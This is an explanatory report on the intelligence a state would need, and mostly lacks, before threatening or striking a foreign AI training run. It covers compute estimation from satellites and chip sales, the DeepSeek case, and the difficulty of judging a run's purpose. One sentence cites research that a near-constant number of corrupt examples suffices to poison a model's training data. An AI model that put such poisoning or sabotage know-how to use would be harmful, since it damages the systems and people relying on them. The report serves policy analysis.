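# Acting on Uncertain Intelligence About a Foreign AI Training Run

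## What a state would have to know before threatening a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The models behind chatbots are essentially very large files of numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model a batch of data, mostly text and computer code. The model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. They measure the size of a run by its compute, the total amount of calculation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). The largest runs now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

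Some strategists argue that a state should threaten or use force to stop a rival from completing a training run that could produce a dangerous system. The state making the threat would have to estimate the run's size, its purpose and how dangerous the finished model would be, without observing any of these directly. Governments have gone to war on such estimates before, as in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

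### What a run needs

Large runs use graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialised chips. Because each generation of chip is much faster than the last, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, puts the clusters that train AI models at over 100,000 GPUs, drawing about 150 megawatts. (The article prints 150,000 megawatts, which must be a slip for kilowatts, since 1.5 kilowatts per chip is about right with cooling and networking included.) The article forecasts that a single run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. Answering users' queries with a finished model takes about half the power of a training facility, and much the same hardware can do either job, so high power use does not by itself reveal a training run.

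Money and people are the other constraints. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and that worldwide spending on data centres will reach almost $1 trillion. The most important staff are elite engineers and data scientists, and a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) puts their number in the hundreds. It also describes a much larger but still limited pool of electricians and other skilled workers who can build the sites. Data leaves the least trace, since a training set fits on a modest number of disks.

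A foreign intelligence service can try to estimate the chips, power and money behind a training run, but it has no telltale sign that separates one kind of run from another. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment facilities and leave radiological signatures. Advanced AI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have.

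### Why some strategists want to threaten force

These strategists worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists the "wonder-weapons" that people expect from it: a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, sensing good enough to find a rival's hidden nuclear arsenal, or a system that outthinks human commanders. If any of these were possible, the first state to get one might win before anyone could respond, and a rival that waited for proof would act too late.

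The best-known proposal for deterring states from seeking sole dominance in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, put it forward in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* traces the argument to a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain, and will therefore use force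 to prevent it. Whether MAIM can work is disputed, and Frelinger and Mueller of RAND would have the United States build up its resilience to rivals' AI instead of trying to restrict their progress.

Some of this sabotage would be cheap and covert. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research finding that the number of corrupt examples needed to poison a model's training data stays nearly constant however large the dataset grows. Bombing is different because, as the Modern War Institute notes, most American and Chinese data centres will stand inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Threatening a Chinese run with missiles would therefore mean threatening the Chinese mainland.

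In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration who now works there. Stokes assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would compete in that world. Two of his recommendations directly concern foreign training runs. The US government should develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of leading systems, and it should conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

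The executive summary does not define "intervene". According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes wants the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures. If a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first, the options would include strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, even before AGI existed. He ranks strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French site Developpez.com put this judgment at the top of its article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

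At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what they would have to know before they could justify military strikes. The South China Morning Post and The Star both covered the event under the headline *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then used the science to work out policy. In discussing whether to steal Chinese AGI technology, Stokes also concedes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. That weakness would also hamper any attempt to find out what a training run is for.

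William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said in the same article that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack them over future uses that might not come about. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) opened its headline with "Utterly reckless" in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), and complained that a still hypothetical technology had become a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked the idea as a plan to "simply bomb" the data centres and wrongly told readers that Stokes considers AGI inevitable.

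Stokes and Hartung disagree less about the danger of war than the headlines suggest. Their disagreement is about evidence. Stokes treats the shortage of evidence as a problem that agencies can work on by deciding what they need to know and then collecting it. Hartung's wording suggests a deeper doubt, that no amount of present evidence about a data centre can establish what its owners will do with it later. Much of the case for threatening training runs depends on which of them is right.

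Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. A September story in the Wall Street Journal, also published by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), confirmed the attacks and the lasting damage. The sites in both countries were still offline, and Amazon had given no date for completing repairs. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that month that it could not restore the data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Iran also claimed in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according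 to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

These attacks show that drones can knock out a data centre for more than six months, but they are a poor guide to deterring a training run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes the likely motive of such attackers as imposing costs on rivals. An attacker with that motive needs to know little more than an address. A state that wants to stop one particular run, and leave harmless ones alone, needs to know a good deal about what the machines inside are doing.

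### Size, purpose and danger

Size is the amount of compute a run uses. It is the most physical of the three things a state must judge, and chip counts and power readings bear on it more directly than on the other two.

A run's purpose is what its developers intend it to produce, and for whom. This is hard to determine even for a whole country's AI effort, and an analyst studying a single building has much less evidence. Stokes examines China's effort through four lenses and concludes that it is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

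Danger is the harm that the finished model could do. Even its developers can only partly know this in advance, because they learn what a model can do through capability evaluations, tests that include harmful tasks, and they cannot run the final ones until the model exists. Similarly, according to the Perry World House discussion, almost by definition nobody can say in advance what a decisive AGI weapon would look like. Stokes adds that AGI would not automatically produce geopolitical power, and that its emergence might be neither a single event nor visible from outside.

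An invented case shows how the three judgments can differ. Arland has warned its neighbour Belmark not to train any model with more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Arland's analysts are watching a Belmark campus, but they are not certain of any of the following facts about it. The campus holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. Half of the chips are training a new coding assistant that a private firm intends to sell to businesses, and the other half serve the firm's existing customers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and if the chips average 40 percent of that, the training half will use roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. The finished model will be good enough at coding to break into a power grid's control systems without human help.

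Suppose analysts assume that all 100,000 chips are working on the run. They estimate about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and report that Belmark has crossed a compute limit that it has in fact respected. They are right about the run's purpose and foresee the trouble with power grids, but they overestimate the run's size.

Suppose Arland correctly assesses the chips and foresees the model's hacking ability, but notices that Belmark's defence ministry rents the building next door and concludes that Belmark's army has ordered a cyberweapon. Arland then demands that Belmark close a weapons programme it does not have, and Belmark's truthful denials sound like lies.

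The analysts could also count the chips correctly and identify the firm and its customers, but wrongly conclude that a tool for office programmers cannot do much harm. Arland's government stops worrying, and a few months later anyone who obtains the model can use it to attack Arland's grid. A better chip count would not have corrected the mistake about the lease, and neither that nor a spy in the sales department would have revealed what the model could do.

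### Errors, strikes and threats

That last mistake is a miss, which means judging a dangerous run to be harmless or failing to find it at all. A false alarm is the opposite, judging a harmless run to be dangerous. Arland's analysts would have raised a false alarm if the new model had been an ordinary coding tool and they had mistaken it for one that could break a power grid. With the same evidence, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weaker signs, it will miss fewer dangerous runs but attack more harmless sites. It needs better evidence to reduce both.

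Strategists and lawyers also distinguish attacks by how near the threat is. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striking side believes is imminent, as when one army fires on another that is preparing to invade. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Bombing a half-finished training run is preventive in nearly every conceivable case, since the model does not yet exist and its owners may have no plan to attack anyone. MAIM's proponents also use the word "preventive" for the sabotage they have in mind.

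A threat that no one has yet carried out works through the beliefs of the state it targets. To be deterred, that state must believe both that it will be struck if it does the forbidden thing (credibility) and that it will be spared if it does not (assurance). Governments tend to spend their effort on credibility. But suppose Belmark is quite sure that Arland will strike, and also suspects that Arland cannot tell a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one twice the size. Then staying under the limit does not make Belmark any safer, and it may as well train the larger model and build better air defences.

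Intelligence analysts have to report both likelihood, which is how probable they think a conclusion is, and analytic confidence, which is how good they think their evidence for it is. Arland's analysts might put the chance that the run exceeds the limit at 75 percent, based on power readings and chip import records that agree with each other. They might also put the chance that the model could attack a grid at 75 percent, based on one remark by an engineer who has since left the firm. They should have fairly high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second, because one more conversation could move the second to 20 or 95 percent. A minister who hears only "probably" for both conclusions can't tell that the evidence for the second is much weaker.

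## Estimating the size of a foreign run

Analysts can't directly measure a foreign run's compute from outside, so they estimate it in steps. They find a building that could hold the chips, infer its power from the cooling plant, divide by the power each chip needs, multiply by the chips' speed and the length of the run, and then judge how much of that compute went into one model. An error at any step carries into the final estimate. Much of the public work on these steps comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its AI data and calculations. Its mistakes therefore give a fair idea of how accurate analysts can be without secret sources.

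### Finding the building

A large AI data centre is easy to spot from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch's researchers usually start from a news report, a permit or a company announcement and then search satellite images of the area. On 3 December 2026 they estimated that their database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Earlier that year, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) had cited a figure of 15 percent, so further searching found much of the missing capacity. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits, so an analyst studying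 China has less to start from.

Smaller data centres are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, put the limit of detection near 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate rests on this single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The classifier's success with large data centres also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would flag by mistake, which matters a great deal to a state choosing what to threaten.

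Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a boundary of roughly this size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, builders use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

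Electricity records could help, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has counted do too, and a utility in a hostile country will not hand over its records. Infrared images can show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, a sign that chips are running inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellite methods as usable within a year, but they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from ordinary ones.

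All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding anything. If a government is hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult, partly because the hardware needs frequent repair. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many such faults need a technician to reseat a part or clean a cable, so they consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, less likely than underground or disguised sites on land. A large hidden cluster anywhere needs builders, technicians and deliveries of spare parts, and any of the people involved may talk.

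### From cooling plant to chips

Once analysts have located a building, they can estimate the power available to its computers from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. Analysts multiply that estimate by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

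Based on the product specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI has had another figure to compare, its estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, and it estimates that 80 percent of them are within a factor of 1.4. That is impressive, but its researchers tuned the model on the same reference cases, which come from sites with permits or owners who share information. They have also made larger errors, such as mistaking a set of air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

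Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building, or about its power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is partly a reply to them. For Colossus, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, estimating power use from cooling gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The study concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for judging what a finished site is doing.

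The next step is to divide the power by the power needed per chip. An H100 uses about 700 watts, but its server and the network also need power. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out the server's share from data sheets, and for other makers' chips it multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover both server and network. That factor would put an H100 at about 1.2 kilowatts before cooling, while Teague and colleagues' estimate is close to the 1.5 kilowatts given earlier. The type of chip makes a bigger difference than the choice of overhead estimate. Colossus 2, also in Memphis and the largest known AI data centre by compute, has 946 megawatts for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, or 2.1 kilowatts each, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less work per watt. The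 same 100 megawatts would supply about 118,000 H100-equivalents at the Colossus 2 ratio and 48,000 at the Horinger one.

Horinger also shows how much inference goes into a single figure. Its researchers treated coloured streaks left in the images by moving fans, and cars parked outside, as signs that buildings were operating. They assumed the Huawei chips inside were those on sale at the time, and cut the count to match a reported 76 percent occupancy of server racks in the surrounding district. Each assumption is sensible, but a host government that wanted to mislead could interfere with the evidence for most of them.

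### Counting chips from the sales side

Analysts can also start from total chip production. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, so total production is far easier to estimate than the number of chips in any one building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners uses Nvidia's revenue statements, industry analysts' estimates and buyers' capital spending to divide that production among the buyers.

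Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips can be traced to an owning company. These must be H100-equivalents, since other accounts of the same data give about 20 million of those. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they offer as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, because Colossus 2 alone holds about a million H100-equivalents.

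Data on who owns AI chips does not show who is using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, and it counts rented chips under the company that owns them. It also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of all China's compute. The paper combines two estimates. One adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the total up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells.

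The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, and the model allows anything from 10 to 80 percent. The allegations are uncertain too. The largest item after the Supermicro indictment concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the model allows for none of the missing 50,000 having gone to China.

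ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower median, 452,000, with a range that largely overlaps. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates draw on an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security. The American prosecution in the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

### A worked estimate

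Suppose Arland's analysts find another Belmark site and put its power at 100 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site would hold about 77,000 of them. The analysts allow for this count being off by a factor of two either way, because the chips could be older or newer than they think and the power reading may be off. They assume the chips achieve 30 to 40 percent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a run of ninety days. They have no evidence about how much of the site is used for the run, so they allow anything from a tenth to all of it.

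| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents on site | 38,000 | 154,000 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 40% |
| Compute of the whole site in 90 days | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Share of the site given to the run | one tenth | all |
| Compute of the run | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The estimate ranges from roughly 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of more than fifty. Uncertainty about the share of the site used for the run contributes a factor of ten, the chip count a factor of four, and the working speed a factor of only 1.3. Better satellite images would therefore help less than information from someone who knows how the firm divides up its machines. The upper end could be higher, because the table uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training.

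The extremes are unlikely, since the errors would all have to point the same way. But to turn the table into a probability, the analysts must decide how likely each share is. Arland's limit is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the factor of two on the chip count covers 90 percent of cases and the analysts treat every share between a tenth and the whole as equally likely, the chance that the run breaks the limit is about one in six. If they instead think a share below a third is as likely as one above it, the chance falls to about one in twelve. Nothing in the images of the site favours either assumption, so intelligence analysts would call this a likelihood with low analytic confidence.

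### Where the proposed limits fall

Several proposed treaties would cap the compute of a training run, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare their figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would monitor runs from 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets the ceiling at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷ and would require licences from 10²⁵.

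The estimate for the Belmark site lies entirely below the highest of these ceilings and entirely above the lowest, though a small part at the bottom of its range straddles the 10²⁵ ceiling. So Arland could be fairly sure whether the site broke a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷, but quite unsure whether it broke Arland's own limit. However, small sites can break a low limit. On the same assumptions as before, with chips at 35 percent of peak speed, a ninety-day run that just reaches each ceiling would need the following.

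| Ceiling | Proposed by | H100-equivalents | Power | Visibility from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 370 | 0.5 MW | Resembles many ordinary buildings |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,700 | 5 MW | Below the size that satellites reliably find |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 370,000 | 480 MW | Equal to the fifth-largest known site |

A patient developer could use half the chips for twice as long. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time, towards sizes that outsiders cannot find. (How well compute predicts danger in the first place is a separate question.)

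Miotti and colleagues would also cap computing speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10²⁰. An outside state can check a speed limit more easily because it needs to know only how many chips are linked, not what they were doing for three months. The Belmark site can perform between 3.8 × 10¹⁹ and 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which exceeds the lower cap and may exceed the higher one. Such a cap would cover sites that serve chatbot users as well as sites that train models, so it offers more certainty about size but does not single out dangerous runs.

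### The DeepSeek dispute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models of the time and seemed to have cost very little. The figure that drew attention, about $5.5 million, covered only the main training phase of V3, the model underneath R1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* works through the arithmetic using DeepSeek's technical report. According to the report, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for the Chinese market. They took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (pieces of text), and the training data contained 14.8 trillion. That makes about 55 days and 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

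In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that this was a small part of the company's costs. According to TechSpot's summary, they estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which were spread over several places and used for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. They put the total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion.

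The two figures are compatible because one is the price of a single run and the other is the value of the machines that made the run possible. A company also needs those machines for the many experiments it must do before it can get a final run right in one attempt. If SemiAnalysis is right, the V3 run used about 4 percent of the company's chips, well under the one tenth at the lower end of the worked estimate. An agency that had located every chip and assumed they were all training one model would have overestimated the number used for the run by a factor of about 25.

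The run was also small enough to escape notice. Two thousand H800s need about 2.7 megawatts, less than the largest of the four sites that Clymer's classifier missed. At 35 percent of peak speed, they would have performed roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the proposed ceilings, only the one from Scher and colleagues would have forbidden the run.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which reported that senior American policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The site inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no proper warning. The officials' statements are weak evidence of what their agencies knew, and the agencies' own reports are secret. But DeepSeek had published the details of the V3 run, and Patel and colleagues point out that they had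 been writing about the company for months. More satellite images would not have helped. Officials seem to have lacked someone to tell them that a run of this size could produce a model that good.

### What is known of Chinese developers' compute

For China as a whole, ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One of its writers added up the supply, and another separately estimated how much compute Chinese models need for training and daily use. They reached almost the same number, but both would be shocked if it were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. The supply includes about 460,000 from legal imports, about 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, and the 452,000 from smuggling already mentioned.

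The largest and least certain part, about a million H100-equivalents with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, is in other countries. Chinese companies build data centres abroad or rent from cloud firms, much of it in Southeast Asia, and use the chips over the internet. A run that worried Washington could therefore take place in Malaysia on American-owned machines. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That argument is weak because the chips in a run need to exchange data quickly with each other, not with developers in China.

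A country's total compute puts only a loose limit on the size of a single run. A tenth of a national total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, if linked, could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. Known Chinese sites are much smaller than that. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon on its own. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

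The type of chip Chinese developers train on matters, as well as the number they have. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for training as long as they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If so, the smuggled and rented chips, which are the hardest for outsiders to count, are also the most likely to be training the strongest models.

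There is much less evidence on individual companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute used by five leading developers, all of which belong to American companies. For DeepSeek, analysts are working from a leaked transcript in which a speaker named Liang describes the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in some detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* assesses what DeepSeek could realistically do with its reported compute. It also examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Such claims can err in either direction. A company may exaggerate to please investors or officials, and one that holds smuggled chips has a strong incentive to credit its results to domestic ones.

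### One run in several buildings

Estimating a run's size from a building assumes that the whole run happens at one site. Developers have preferred this because the chips must keep combining their results, and links inside a building are much faster than links between cities. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each group of chips work alone for a while before synchronising with the others, so a developer can spread one run over several sites with some loss of efficiency.

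There is little practical evidence of large distributed training runs in China. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a computing infrastructure vendor, describes a network that China switched on in December 2025 to link computing centres in 40 cities. The post repeats a claim that the network reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model across the network.

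If a developer split a run across several sites, analysts could underestimate its size by missing buildings they had not connected to it. The risk in the worked estimate was the opposite, that they would count chips in the building that had nothing to do with the run. A run that reached Arland's limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days would need about 73,000 H100-equivalents and 95 megawatts. Divided equally among ten sites, it would need just under 10 megawatts at each, a level at which satellite detection begins to fail, and an analyst who found only one site would estimate a tenth of the true size. It can be unclear whether even neighbouring buildings are part of the same run. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, but notes that they may not share a network.

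Splitting a run across several cities does create one new kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a training cluster's distinctive traffic normally stays on its internal network, where eavesdroppers cannot see it. A split run has to send some of that traffic over long-distance lines, and a regular pulse of data between sites might reveal the run. But the methods that make split runs practical work by reducing this traffic, so there will be less of it to detect as they improve.

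## Judging what a run is for

Even if Arland's analysts knew exactly how many chips were in a Belmark building, they would still have to find out what Belmark wanted the chips for, and they would find few clues in the building itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning about its own map of data centres that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". Cloud companies and the developers who rent from them sometimes keep secret which developer uses which building.

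### One building, many uses

An AI chip multiplies large grids of numbers, and nearly every use of modern AI consists mostly of that operation. A company can train a chatbot on a cluster, then use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and later rent them to protein researchers. A defence ministry could then rent them to analyse drone footage. Each change of use requires only different software.

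An analyst with readings from the site's power line could tell some of these uses apart. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand rises and falls sharply. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts while they trained Llama 3. Chips that serve customers work on separate requests, and their load tends to follow the customers' waking hours. But operators try to smooth out the swings, and the pattern is harder to read at a site that does both jobs at once. Even a clear reading would show only that a model was being trained, not what kind of model it was. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took just over 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would put it above the treaty ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

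The purpose of a general model may also be undecided during the run. Developers first train it on a broad range of text and code, which takes most of the run's compute, and then adapt it to particular jobs using much less. A firm's office assistant and an army's planning tool can start from the same parameters. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's published Llama models into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. An analyst who watched Meta train Llama and correctly judged that Meta had no such use in mind could not have predicted ChatBIT from that judgment.

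### Clues from owners, staff, purchases and plans

Ownership is the easiest clue to collect. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by an intelligence company and a Washington think tank, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them had documented ties to the military, defence contractors or sanctioned bodies. That is about one in ten, which sounds alarming until one asks what a tie shows about a particular run. Beijing deliberately multiplies such ties. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, it encourages the armed forces and state defence conglomerates to work more closely with civilian firms. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

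To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in twenty large Belmark runs is for the army, that 80 percent of the army's runs have a visible military tie, and that 10 percent of civilian runs have one too. An analyst who finds a tie should then raise the estimated chance of an army run from 5 percent to about 30 percent. If Belmark adopts its own fusion policy and 60 percent of civilian runs acquire a tie, the same discovery raises the chance only to about 7 percent, so the clue loses value as the policy succeeds. The test would work no better on American sites, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all hold cloud contracts with the Pentagon.

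Staff can reveal more about a run's purpose, because experts are scarce and usually publish. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described the work of some 30 Chinese organisations and built a prototype "watchboard" to track people, institutions and research over time. They chose the organisations partly for their published research and declared intentions, so the method works best on people who work openly. They concede that they may have overlooked something transformative in a provincial laboratory, or even in plain sight.

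A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, correctly inferred a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it. The same inference is weaker for AI, because leading companies now routinely withhold technical details from competitors, and a laboratory that stops publishing may only be protecting its profits.

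Procurement records show what an army wants to buy. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are good evidence that the PLA wants AI but poor evidence about any single training run, since an army need not advertise its most sensitive purchases and may never receive what it asks for. A purchase with two possible uses can also mislead analysts, as happened with the aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war.

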